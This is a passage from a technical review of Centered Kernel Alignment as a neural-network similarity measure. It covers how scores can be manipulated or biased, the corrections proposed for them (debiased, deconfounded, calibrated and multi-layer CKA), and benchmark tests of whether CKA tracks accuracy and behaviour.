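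In a trained network, one can choose v so that the shift does not change a classifier's decisions. A linear classifier decides by the inner product of an activation x with a weight vector w. If v is at right angles to w, then x + cv has the same inner product with w as x does, however large c is. Davari and colleagues chose v this way when they shifted the activations of a whole CIFAR-10 class. CKA fell to about 0, averaged over all ten classes. A single image had to move much farther than a whole class to lower CKA as much.

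### How the same shift can raise a score

The theorem compares a layer with a shifted copy of itself, so it explains how a score can fall. But shifting the same inputs in two layers raises the score between them. Both Gram matrices then contain a large multiple of the same matrix uuᵀ, and CKA approaches 1 whatever else the layers contain.

For example, two unrelated representations of 10,000 inputs in 512 dimensions, with activation vectors of length 1, have a CKA of about 0.05. If each representation gains a neuron that equals 5 on the same 100 inputs and 0 on the rest, CKA rises to 0.97. After centering, this neuron contributes about 6.1 million to the numerator of CKA and to each squared norm in the denominator, while everything else contributes about 0.2 million to each squared norm. With a value of 10 instead of 5, CKA rises to 0.998. If the next layer gives the extra neuron a weight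 of zero, the outputs of both networks do not change.

A plot of the manipulated network suggests that training produced something similar. Davari and colleagues took the convolutional network with high scores between all layers and plotted its last hidden layer along the two largest principal components. In the original network, the images form one broad cloud. In the manipulated network, a group of images from a single class lies so far from the rest that the plot's axes extend several times as far. The loss didn't specifically require moving a group of images. The plot shows only one layer, so it doesn't prove that the same images moved in the other layers, but moving them in every layer would be an efficient way to satisfy the loss.

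Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together, including one based on orthogonal Procrustes. The extra-neuron example supports this, because the normalized Bures similarity, which is related to Procrustes, rises only from about 0.19 to 0.35 when CKA rises from 0.05 to 0.97. A larger shift would eventually raise the Bures similarity too.

### Lowering the score with noise, copies and rescaling

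Later papers describe other ways to change CKA while preserving the relevant computation. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) wanted to train recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, to solve a task in an unusual way. They planned to train one network normally and then penalize a second for being similar to it. They decided against using CKA for the penalty because the second network could lower the score by keeping the old solution and adding irrelevant activity.

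The derivation compares two networks. The first represents P inputs using only k directions. The second has the same k directions plus strong random noise in many others. As the noise grows, it dominates the second network's Gram matrix, which becomes nearly proportional to the identity matrix, as if each input resembled only itself. CKA then falls to at most about √(k/P). With 3 directions and 10,000 inputs, that is less than 0.02, even though the second network contains everything in the first.

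Linear regression from the noisy network to the clean one still works perfectly, since it can ignore the noise. Qian and Pehlevan therefore penalized a good regression fit in that direction. Their networks found different solutions, which behaved differently under unusual conditions. In a memory task, one of these networks clearly beat the normally trained networks when noise was high and the memory period was long, but did clearly worse when the memory period was short. The normally trained networks usually did better in the conditions used for training, so some of the differences may only reflect a harder training problem.

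*Contravariance Theory* has an even simpler construction. Two networks compute the same function from the same two uncorrelated features of equal variance. Network A has M copies of the first feature and one of the second, while network B has one copy of the first and M of the second. Each network divides the outgoing weight equally among the copies, so the next layer receives exactly the same input in both. Then

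    CKA(A, B) = 2M / (M² + 1)

The CKA score is 0.8 for two copies, about 0.38 for five and about 0.20 for ten, even though a linear map turns either representation into the other without error.

Davari and colleagues tested linear maps more generally by multiplying their two-cube data by random invertible matrices, and CKA often fell to about 0. Kornblith and colleagues' theorem against similarity measures that ignore such maps does not apply to layers with fewer neurons than input examples. Davari and colleagues note that the last layers of large models are often this narrow, so a measure could reasonably ignore the maps there.

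Noise and copying are reasons to distrust a low CKA score. They can also raise scores, because anything that dominates a Gram matrix can make it resemble another one.

### Approaching 1 with a different function

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) prove a result about high CKA scores in networks with one hidden layer. They consider a large family of weight changes that leave the output unchanged for every possible input. These changes can affect the hidden layer only by adding, duplicating or rescaling neurons. Each neuron contributes its own term to the Gram matrix, so the changes can add terms and reweight existing ones without changing the function the network computes.

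As a network gets wider, the range of similarity scores it can have with a fixed reference grows, up to limits that don't depend on what the network computes. If the reference is another network with the same kind of neurons (ReLU neurons, for example), the upper limit is 1, even if the two networks compute entirely different functions. To reach this limit, one adds the reference network's neurons to the first network so that their effects on the output cancel, then duplicates and rescales them until they dominate the score.

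Theiss and colleagues measure similarity by the correlation between the off-diagonal entries of uncentered Gram matrices, but the construction also works for CKA. Suppose two networks' representations have Gram matrices with the same norm and a CKA of 0.05. Adding the second network's neurons to the first at twice their original scale raises its CKA with the second network to 0.97, and adding them at three times the scale raises it to 0.99. The added neurons have outgoing weights of zero, so the first network's outputs don't change.

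Theiss and colleagues illustrate the result with XOR, the task of answering "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Training from random starting weights produced six different solutions with two hidden neurons each, in two families that solve the task with different functions. By enlarging such networks, they obtained pairs with different functions but highly correlated Gram matrices, and pairs with exactly the same function but almost uncorrelated Gram matrices. Braun, Grant and Saxe had already proved in 2025 that linear networks can compute different functions with similar representations, or the same function with dissimilar ones.

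This result establishes what is possible, but the large networks were constructed rather than produced by ordinary training. Theiss and colleagues also give a reason to expect fewer such cases in practice. Under certain conditions, the versions of a network that compute the same function with the smallest sum of squared weights have no idle neurons, and each feature's weight in the Gram matrix reflects its contribution to the output. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, pushes networks toward this minimum. It doesn't guarantee that they reach it, and Davari and colleagues used weight decay when they trained their base network.

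### Optimizing the score itself

The noise that Cloos and colleagues adjusted to resemble brain recordings produces no outputs, so its function can only mean the information a classifier can decode from it. They also examined how high the noise's similarity score had to be before a classifier could decode nearly as much about the task from the noise as from the recordings. On one dataset, the required score ranged from less than 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the similarity measure. For a single Procrustes-based measure, it was about 0.5 on one dataset and more than 0.8 on another.

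This method could help users of CKA interpret a score. Before treating 0.95 as high, they could optimize random data to reach 0.95 on their own dataset and check whether the optimized data contains the information they care about. If it doesn't, a score of 0.95 is not evidence that the other network contains that information.

The most direct test of the high-score rule would be to train a network to change its outputs while its CKA with the original stays near 1. This experiment seems to be missing from the literature. It would need only small changes to Davari and colleagues' loss, replacing the layer table with CKA to the original network and distillation with a reward for different predictions. The constructions above suggest that the training would succeed easily in a wide network, but they don't show how much behavior would change without idle neurons or a distant group of inputs.

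### Ordinary models and models of unknown origin

Davari and colleagues write that they do not want to cast doubt on CKA or on recent work that uses it, and that some of the transformations they study may not occur in many applications. This caveat is fair because ordinary training does not optimize for a particular CKA score. Showing that a network can easily be trained to reach a chosen score is therefore weak evidence about how often misleading scores arise by accident.

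The caveat is less reassuring when someone has a reason to mislead. A 2022 version of the work was titled *Deceiving the CKA Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. In the later paper, the team urges particular caution when the procedure that produced a model is unknown, inconsistent or uncontrolled, as with openly shared pretrained models. Someone who wanted an altered model to pass a CKA comparison could add the score to the training loss, as the team did. Testing on new images might not expose this, since the wide networks kept their new CKA tables on lymph-node scans.

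Recomputing the score without the most distant inputs would catch some cases. In the extra-neuron example, leaving out the 100 shifted inputs brings CKA back down from 0.97 to about 0.05. This check would not catch a network that contains enlarged copies of another network's neurons, because none of the inputs has to stand out from the rest in that case.

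## High scores between networks that have not learned the same thing

Davari and colleagues had to train their networks to reach the scores they wanted, but ordinary comparisons can also give high scores between networks that have learned different things, or nothing at all. The usual way of estimating CKA raises the score, and giving both networks the same images raises it further.

### What unrelated representations score

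Two tables of independent random numbers, each with 100 rows for the inputs and 10,000 columns for the features, have a CKA of about 0.99 even though they are unrelated. Rows of 10,000 random numbers are almost at right angles to one another, so each table's Gram matrix is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. This makes the two Gram matrices close to each other.

For n inputs and p features, the expected score is about p/(p + n). This is why, in an earlier example, 100 inputs in 512 dimensions still scored 0.84 after they had all moved to unrelated positions.

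| Inputs | Features | CKA of unrelated random representations | Typical deviation from 0 of debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.014 |

The last column gives debiased CKA, a corrected estimator that Kornblith and colleagues added in an updated version of their paper. The bias comes from the diagonals of the two Gram matrices, where each input is compared with itself. These entries are positive whether or not the representations have anything in common. The debiased estimator sets them to zero before centering and leaves them at zero. To center every other entry, it subtracts the entry's row sum and column sum, each divided by n − 2, then adds the sum of the whole matrix divided by (n − 1)(n − 2). The score is still the cosine similarity between the two matrices, but it can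 now be negative.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, prove that debiased CKA averages exactly zero after the rows of one representation are shuffled, which pairs each input with a random one. With n inputs, the typical deviation from zero is √(2/(n(n − 3))). Debiasing therefore removes this kind of false similarity on average, and leaves little noise with 100 inputs or more. The estimate is still biased for networks that really are similar, and Xiong and colleagues proved that no correction can remove that bias.

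The value p/(p + n) applies to features that vary equally in all directions, and trained layers rarely do. For ordinary CKA, Shi and colleagues give the exact average after shuffling, a result that statisticians already had for the RV coefficient:

    average CKA after shuffling = √(D_X × D_Y) / (n − 1)

Here D is the effective dimension of a representation, the squared sum of its variances divided by the sum of their squares. It is 100 for a layer with 100 equal variances, but 3.9 for the earlier layer with one variance of 100 and 99 variances of 1. Two layers with the same number of neurons can therefore have very different chance scores.

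In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) first tested the effect of the bias by comparing a random 1,024-by-1,024 matrix with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. By the approximation they cite, ordinary CKA should rise from about 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. The debiased score correctly showed no similarity at any width.

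They then compared two image networks with recordings from people who had looked at the same pictures. Functional MRI recordings covered 720 images, with about 1,000 measurement points in the primary visual cortex, and recordings from magnetic sensors around the head covered 1,854 images. As a control, they shuffled the brain data so that the network activations for each picture were paired with the brain response to a different one. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher with the correct pairing than with the shuffled one for the MRI data, and the two were equal for the magnetic data. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data. With the correct pairing, it showed a small similarity in the MRI data and none in the magnetic data. Only the debiased version reproduced the established finding that early visual areas match early network layers best and later areas match later layers.

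Brain recordings have a further problem because they cover only a few of the neurons in an area. Chun (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, points out that the usual corrections account for the limited number of inputs but not of neurons, and proposes an estimator that corrects for both. The limit on neurons matters less for artificial networks, where one can record every neuron in a layer.

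### Random networks that see the same images

Debiasing doesn't help when two representations are similar because their inputs are the same. Suppose a layer multiplies the centered pixel values P by a matrix W of independent random weights. Its Gram matrix is PWWᵀPᵀ. On average WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity, so the average Gram matrix is a multiple of PPᵀ, the Gram matrix of the pixels. With m neurons and pixels of effective dimension D, two such layers with separate random weights have a CKA of about m/(m + D). If D is 10 and m is 1,000, the CKA is about 0.99. Real first layers are convolutional and nonlinear, so this is only a rough guide, but it explains how two untrained layers can have a high CKA.

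In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks from a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, that had been pretrained on the photograph collection ImageNet. They did this by adding separate random noise, with a standard deviation of 1, to every weight. On the first layer, CKA was 0.99 between the two random networks but 0.95 between the intact pretrained network and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, even though the second pair shared useful features.

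Their correction, deconfounded CKA, removes the similarity that the raw inputs already had:

1. Compute the Gram matrix of the raw inputs, K₀.
2. For each network's Gram matrix K, find the number α that makes αK₀ as close to K as possible. This is an ordinary regression with one coefficient, which treats each matrix as a long list of numbers.
3. Subtract αK₀ from K and keep the remainder.
4. The remainder may have negative eigenvalues, which a Gram matrix cannot have. Drop those and rescale what is left.
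5. Compute CKA between the two corrected matrices.

The random pair's score fell from 0.99 to 0.43, and the trained pair's fell from 0.95 to 0.72. The trained pair now scores higher, as expected, but 0.43 is still high for two random networks.

If both networks' Gram matrices have a cosine similarity of r with K₀, and we skip step 4, the corrected score is (CKA − r²)/(1 − r²). A fall from 0.99 to 0.43 then requires r² of about 0.98. The correction would have removed about 98% of each matrix, measured by squared entries, and 0.43 would be the similarity of the remaining 2%. For the trained pair, about 18% would remain.

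This demonstration also used only 20 images and the ordinary, biased estimator. With 20 inputs, two corrected matrices that each had an effective dimension of 8 would score 0.42 by chance. Cui and colleagues don't report the effective dimension, so it's unclear how much of the 0.43 comes from shared inputs that the regression missed and how much from the small sample. Debiasing would have separated the two fairly well, since its typical error with 20 inputs is about 0.08.

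Their other tests used more data:

| Test | CKA | Deconfounded CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trained pairs that score clearly above random pairs | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Share of noisy copies ranked reliably by amount of noise, over 19 kinds of image corruption | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Rank correlation with similarity of the training domains, images | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| The same, languages | −0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rank correlation with closeness in out-of-distribution accuracy | 0.139 | 0.145 |

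The first test compared pairs of ResNets with fully random weights to trained pairs, each made up of the ImageNet network and one trained on CIFAR-10. In the third and fourth blocks of layers, deconfounded CKA separated every trained pair from the random ones, while ordinary CKA separated none. Neither version separated any in later blocks, perhaps because the two training sets contain different classes and the networks really differ there.

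The largest gain was in the language test. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian and compared each version with the original. They expected the Russian version to be less similar to the original than the English version, because Russian text differs greatly from English, which made up the largest share of the original training data. Ordinary CKA was still high for the Russian version because they computed it on Russian sentences, and both models reflected the similarities among those sentences. With only four languages to rank, the change from −0.23 to 0.72 is less impressive than it looks. The gain on out-of-distribution accuracy is too small to matter.

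The correction assumes that the similarity of the inputs adds to what the network contributes. This is more plausible near the input than after many nonlinear layers, and the correction helped most in shallow layers. Cui and colleagues also tried subtracting the previous layer's similarities instead, which helped in deeper blocks but discards everything earlier layers contributed. They expect corrected scores to differ little from ordinary CKA when all comparisons use a single dataset.

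Deconfounded CKA also misses some real matches. If two layers both pass the pixels on unchanged, they do exactly the same thing, but the regression would leave nothing to compare. The method is therefore better for testing what networks add to their inputs than for measuring in general whether they match.

### True labels, random labels and no training

Davari and colleagues ran a more direct comparison with three versions of a nine-layer convolutional network. They trained one on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and another on the same images with random labels, which it could only memorize, and left the third untrained. Over five random seeds, they found "relatively high CKA values" between the early layers of the correctly trained network and those of the other two. They plot the scores for each layer but don't give a table of values.

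In the first two layers, the scores were high whether or not the networks had started from the same random weights, so a shared starting point was not the cause. The scores also came from an estimator that corrects for small samples, so estimator bias is an unlikely cause. The most likely cause is the shared images, since these layers are only one or two convolutions away from the pixels.

Davari and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the layers nevertheless differ. First, the convolution filters look drastically different across the three networks. This is weak evidence, because filters that look different can still produce the same representation up to a rotation. The better evidence comes from linear probes, which they trained on the first two layers using the correct labels. The probes' accuracy on test images differed between the networks, so a high score did not mean that the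 layers were equally useful for the task. These differences, like the scores, appear only in a plot.

This comparison undermines the common inference that two networks have learned the same low-level features if their early layers have a high CKA score, because an untrained network has learned no features. It doesn't cast doubt on high scores in late layers, where the three networks must differ if one classifies new images well and the others can't. Davari and colleagues did not compute deconfounded CKA for these networks, which would show how much of the early-layer similarity is due to the images.

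### A few images with the same background

Some inputs contribute far more to the score than others. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) reported that very wide or deep networks contain long runs of layers with almost the same representation, which appear as bright blocks in a CKA heat map. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced these blocks to a small group of images, though they had seemed to be a property of the network as a whole.

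In the layers of a block, the first principal component holds most of the variance. CKA weights components by the square of their variance, so the score depends almost entirely on whether two layers share that first component.

When Nguyen and colleagues measured how far each test image lay along that component, most images lay close to zero, but a few were orders of magnitude further out than the median. In one 164-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the outlying images all had blue backgrounds, while in another with the same design but a different random seed, they had white backgrounds. Plain blue images activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did, and plain white ones activated it much less.

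The team then left the most extreme images out of the comparison. Removing 10% of them eliminated the block in all three networks they examined, and in one network removing 1% was enough. They had already used an unbiased estimator for the terms of CKA, so debiasing does not remove this effect. Other kernels gave weaker blocks, which also disappeared without the extreme images.

The layers really do pass on a large signal for blue backgrounds, so this similarity isn't false in the same way as the 0.99 between random tables. But the score mostly reflects how the layers process a few images, even though it appears to describe all of them. It also compares layers within one network. Between networks with different seeds, the layers in the blocks were very dissimilar because each network had its own dominant images. Two networks can therefore have similar heat maps but different representations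 inside the blocks, and so can one network at different points in training. In a 110-layer network, the heat map hardly changed after the 20th of 300 passes through the data, but the representations in the block and the images that dominated them kept changing long afterwards.

Nguyen and colleagues also prevented the blocks by penalizing, during training, any layer whose first component held more than 20% of the variance. Accuracy didn't fall, and on CIFAR-100 it rose slightly. Randomly altering the colors of the training images also weakened the blocks. They mainly studied large networks trained on small datasets, so their results don't show how common dominant images are in today's much larger models, which are trained on far more varied data.

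Even without extreme images, a few broad categories can dominate the score. Suppose two networks each place ten classes at equal distances, and these class differences account for half of the variance in each network. The other half is variation within classes, spread over 500 directions and unrelated between the networks. With many inputs, CKA is still about 0.98, because the class differences are concentrated in nine directions. *Dogs aren’t Cars* (2026), which won both tracks of a challenge on comparing representations, reports this problem in real vision models. The models with the highest CKA similarity to each other had the lowest capacity, and the entry attributes this to their limited ability to represent anything beyond the categories. Using only images of dog breeds revealed differences between architectures that the mixed images had hidden.

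Here the networks have learned the same categories. Comparing them on a narrow set of images removes the part of the score that comes from those categories, but such a set is usually small, so the comparison needs the debiased estimator.

### Scores measured against chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that no similarity score can be interpreted without a baseline, and propose a way to obtain one for any measure. They shuffle the rows of one representation, recompute the score, and repeat this 200 times. They then set a threshold τ that unrelated representations would exceed only 5% of the time, and rescale the score:

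    calibrated score = max(0, (raw score − τ) / (1 − τ))

A raw score of 0.92 with a threshold of 0.90 becomes 0.20, while a raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.47. The lower raw score is therefore better evidence of a relationship. For CKA, the results closely match those of the debiased formula.

Shuffling can also correct for a search over layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score, which tends to rise with the number of pairs. Gröger and colleagues repeat the whole search after each shuffle, so the threshold accounts for this increase.

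Gröger and colleagues applied the calibration method to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that increasingly capable models converge on a common representation of the world, even when some learn from images and others from text. They compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between raw CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86, and calibration reduced it to 0.45. A different measure, which counts how often two models agree on an input's ten nearest neighbors, kept a correlation of about 0.85. Its chance score is about 0.01, however wide the models are. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbors, but found little evidence that the models' overall geometry converges.

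Shi and colleagues reply that the calibration itself can cause the drop. The threshold for a search over layers tends to follow the layers with the highest chance scores, which may not be the layers that match best. Suppose the best raw score rises from 0.50 in a small model to 0.60 in a large one, while the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.45 because another layer of the large model has a high effective dimension. The calibrated score then falls from 0.38 to 0.27. If the large model's best-matching layer has its own threshold of 0.20, calibrating that layer alone would give 0.50.

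For the LLaMA-1 language models, calibrating the maximum turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from each model's features alone. With the original study's preprocessing, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction when they compared only middle layers or only last layers. They consider global convergence an open question. They do not object to baselines as such. Debiased CKA has a chance score of zero at every layer, so no layer can raise the threshold in this way.

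A shuffled baseline tests only whether two representations are related at all. Two untrained networks can easily pass because they receive the same images, even though neither has learned anything. Attributing a score to training also requires the score of untrained networks with the same design on the same inputs. Raw CKA failed a test of this kind on Cui and colleagues' 20 images, where the trained pair scored 0.95 and the random pair scored 0.99.

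## Tests of whether CKA tracks accuracy and generalization

Individual cases show that CKA can mislead, but not how well it works on average. In 2021, Ding and colleagues proposed a way to test whether, across many networks trained in ordinary ways, pairs with lower CKA scores also differ more in behavior. Later benchmarks have built on this test.

They judge a similarity measure as one would judge a statistical test. It should be sensitive, responding to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, ignoring changes that don't. They express all measures as distances, so CKA becomes 1 − CKA.

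### A new seed and a damaged layer

To check specificity, the team compared copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their pretraining random seed. Such networks make similar predictions on familiar data, so matching layers should be close. CKA did fairly well, placing layer 7 of one network closer to layer 7 of the other than to layers 4 or 10 of its own network. Orthogonal Procrustes distance also passed, but only for layers four or five steps apart. PWCCA, a weighted average of canonical correlations, failed because it placed layer 7 further from its counterpart than from any other layer of its own network.

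To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews. They then measured how much they had to delete before the distance from the intact layer exceeded the usual distance between models trained from different seeds.

| Measure | Components deleted by then | Probe accuracy by then |
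|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

When all but about 23 of a layer's 768 components had been removed, the CKA score between the layer and its original was about the same as the score between two intact networks. By then, the accuracy of a probe on the layer had fallen from 80% to below 65%, where guessing gives 50%. The same CKA score could therefore come from two intact networks or from a layer and a badly damaged copy of it. This happens because CKA weights directions by their squared variance, so removing low-variance directions changes the score very little.

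### From two checks to a rank correlation

These checks assume that a change of seed is unimportant, which isn't always true. Ding and colleagues therefore replaced the assumption with a measurement of function:

1. Collect representations that differ in some known way, such as seed or layer depth.
2. Measure one function of each, such as probe accuracy, and take the best performer as the reference.
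3. For every representation, compute its distance from the reference and the difference in function.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the distances and the differences.

Correlations below are Spearman's ρ unless stated otherwise. Spearman's ρ is 1 when both lists have the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Kendall's τ, a related measure, is easier to interpret. If you pick two representations at random and guess that the one further from the reference also differs more in function, you will be right with probability (1 + τ)/2, ignoring ties. The last column of the table gives this probability for CKA.

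| What varies | Function | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | CKA orders a pair correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer depth | Probe, question answering | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 84% |
| BERT: seed and layer depth | Probe, film reviews | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 87% |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | Probe, film reviews | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 78% |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading word overlap | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 66% |
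| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 58% |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 54% |
| ResNet-14: seed and layer depth | Probe, CIFAR-100 | 0.51 | 0.49 | – | 68% |
| ResNet-14: seed and layer depth | Probe, house numbers | 0.37 | 0.36 | – | 63% |
| ResNet-14: seed | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.06 | – | 52% |

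The paper's summary table shows 0.04 for CKA on the corrupted images, but the values in that row are out of order. The appendix, which lists all 19 kinds of corruption, gives averages of 0.057 for ρ and 0.038 for τ.

CKA has the highest correlation in all four layer-depth tests. That fits its success at matching layers, which made it popular. But probe accuracy in BERT depends strongly on depth and only weakly on the seed, so a measure can do well in these tests mainly by putting layers in the right order. This result is therefore less useful for comparing the same layer in two networks than a correlation of 0.9 suggests.

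The fine-tuning test used 100 copies of BERT that started from the same pretrained model and were trained with different seeds to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies did about equally well on sentences like those they were trained on. The other test pairs shared words without one sentence implying the other, as in "the judge thanked the pilot" and "the pilot thanked the judge". Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

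All three measures predicted some of this variation, even though Ding and colleagues computed them only on familiar sentences. This supports using similarity scores, because an ordinary accuracy test on those sentences would have shown little difference between the copies. PWCCA had seemed too sensitive to the seed in the earlier check, but it had the highest correlation here, so part of what it detected was a difference in function.

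CKA's correlation depended heavily on the layer. It was 0.66 at layer 7 but only 0.19 at layer 12, the last layer, where PWCCA reached 0.57 and Procrustes 0.47. From layer 8 onward, PWCCA beat Procrustes and Procrustes beat CKA, both by statistically significant margins. Someone who compares only last layers because they feed the output directly would be using CKA where it did worst in this test.

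### When there is little to track

No measure did well on the antonym, number and corrupted-image tests. Ding and colleagues suggest that this may be because accuracy varied less on these tests than on the word-overlap sentences, or because it is harder to account for two kinds of seed at once. They offer these tests as a challenge for future measures.

CKA can correlate weakly with accuracy because the accuracy differences are mostly chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) examined image networks that differed only in their seeds. They averaged 94.42% accuracy on the test images, but some exceeded 95%. To find out whether the higher-scoring networks were really better, the study split the test images in half and compared each network's accuracy on the two halves. After long training, the two accuracies were almost uncorrelated. A half-point gap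 between two such networks is therefore a very poor guide to how they will compare on new images, and even a perfect measure of lasting differences would not track it. This explanation is weaker for unfamiliar inputs, where differences between seeds can be very large.

Theory also gives a reason to expect weak correlations with accuracy. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analyzed networks with two linear layers and found that neither the level of generalization error nor robustness to input noise forces a network's representation to reflect the task. Robustness to weight noise does, because it leaves the network much less freedom in how it represents the inputs. Two networks can therefore generalize equally well with quite different representations, and a measure that correctly detects the difference will score poorly if it is judged by how well it tracks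 accuracy.

### Twenty-four measures on one benchmark

In *RESI*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of testing to 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Their benchmark, ReSi, uses the last hidden layer, except in a test that compares layers within a network.

Two of the six tests compare similarity with predictions. For each architecture and dataset, the team trained ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, which gives 45 pairs. One test correlates the similarity of each pair with the difference in their accuracy, and the other correlates it with the difference in the probabilities they assign to each class. Three other tests use groups of networks that were trained differently, and check whether pairs from the same group score as more similar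 than pairs from different groups. Depending on the test, the groups differed in how many training labels were random, how reliably an artificial clue gave away the label, or how heavily the team had altered the training examples. The last test checks whether similarity falls as the distance between layers grows.

The paper gives detailed results for one architecture in each domain. These are the results for CKA:

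| Test | GraphSAGE, graphs | BERT, text | ResNet-18, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with difference in accuracy | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 |
| Correlation with difference in outputs | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Separating groups by random labels | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Separating groups by artificial clue | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Separating groups by altered examples | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Correlation with distance between layers | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

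For the three group tests, 1 means perfect separation, and guessing scores the share of pairs that come from the same group.

CKA ranked first overall on language, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or the closely related distance correlation for language models. For images, they prefer a measure that counts how many of an input's nearest neighbors are the same in both networks. No measure did well in every domain, but Procrustes was in the top half in all three.

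Ranking first, however, only means that CKA did better than the other measures tested. In the BERT example, CKA was almost unrelated to differences in accuracy, although it did track differences in the networks' outputs. These results are compatible because networks with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. CKA also did poorly at separating the BERT networks that had learned to rely on the artificial clue from those that had not, a difference that matters when the clue disappears.

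The perfect scores for ResNet-18 are good evidence that CKA can detect large differences in training at the last layer. Davari and colleagues found high CKA for networks trained on random labels, but in the early layers, so the two results do not conflict. A perfect score depends only on the order of the CKA values, so it would be the same if pairs within a group had a CKA of 0.99 and pairs from different groups had a CKA of 0.97.

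Results from more architectures weaken the case that CKA tracks the behavior of image networks. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) lists ReSi results for seven image architectures trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The correlation between CKA distance and the share of images on which two networks disagree was 0.37 for ResNet-18 but 0.08 for ResNet-34, 0.00 and −0.02 for two vision transformers, and −0.24 for VGG-19. The average over all seven is about 0.06, and the average correlation with differences in accuracy is about 0.01. The ResNet-18 result therefore doesn't generalize to other image networks. With only ten networks per architecture, chance alone can produce correlations of 0.2 or 0.3 in either direction, so the negative value for VGG-19 isn't evidence that CKA is misleading there.

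Klabunde and colleagues point out limits in both kinds of test. Two networks may make different predictions because of their final classifiers rather than their representations. Networks from differently trained groups may also have learned more similar things than the team intended, although the team checked the networks' behavior on validation data.

### A version of CKA that combines layers

Khandait and Gerken's own proposal does better on the hardest language tests. It compares whole networks instead of single layers. For each layer, they turn the centered Gram matrix K of n inputs into a table of probabilities:

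    P = 1/n + αK

Here 1/n is added to every entry, and α is a scale factor small enough that no entry is negative. Each row of K sums to 0, so each row of P sums to 1, and P describes a random walk that tends to step from an input to similar ones. Multiplying the tables of several layers gives a walk that takes one step in each layer. Two inputs become strongly linked if they are similar in several layers. The new measure, AD-CKA, applies the CKA formula to the two networks' products. With one layer it is ordinary CKA, because centering removes the 1/n and the normalization cancels α.

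On Ding and colleagues' antonym and number tests, AD-CKA reached correlations of 0.41 and 0.20, compared with 0.23 and 0.12 for CKA. Khandait and Gerken's table labels these figures as Kendall's τ and lists 0.29 and 0.14 as Spearman's ρ for AD-CKA. The labels appear to be swapped, because Ding and colleagues report CKA's 0.23 as ρ. If so, AD-CKA orders a random pair correctly about 64% of the time on antonyms and 57% on numbers, compared with 58% and 54% for CKA.

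On ReSi, AD-CKA raised the correlation with accuracy differences from −0.06 to 0.43 for BERT and from 0.48 to 0.58 for SmolLM2, a newer language model. On images, it lowered the correlation for ResNet-18 from 0.36 to 0.17. Khandait and Gerken chose different layers for each architecture and for each of the two prediction tests. For BERT, they combined five layers spread through the network to predict accuracy but only the last two to predict outputs. Choosing layers this way can inflate a measure's scores if the results inform the choice, and someone comparing two new networks would have to choose layers without knowing the results.

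The gains suggest that a single layer lacks information about behavior that other layers contain. But AD-CKA, like CKA, gives little weight to low-variance directions. In the product, the 1/n terms drop out, leaving a multiple of the layers' Gram matrices multiplied together. If the layers share principal components, each component's variances are multiplied across layers, so low-variance components contribute even less than in ordinary CKA. A measure can therefore track average behavior better and still miss a behavior that depends on a low-variance direction.

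### Language models that play games together

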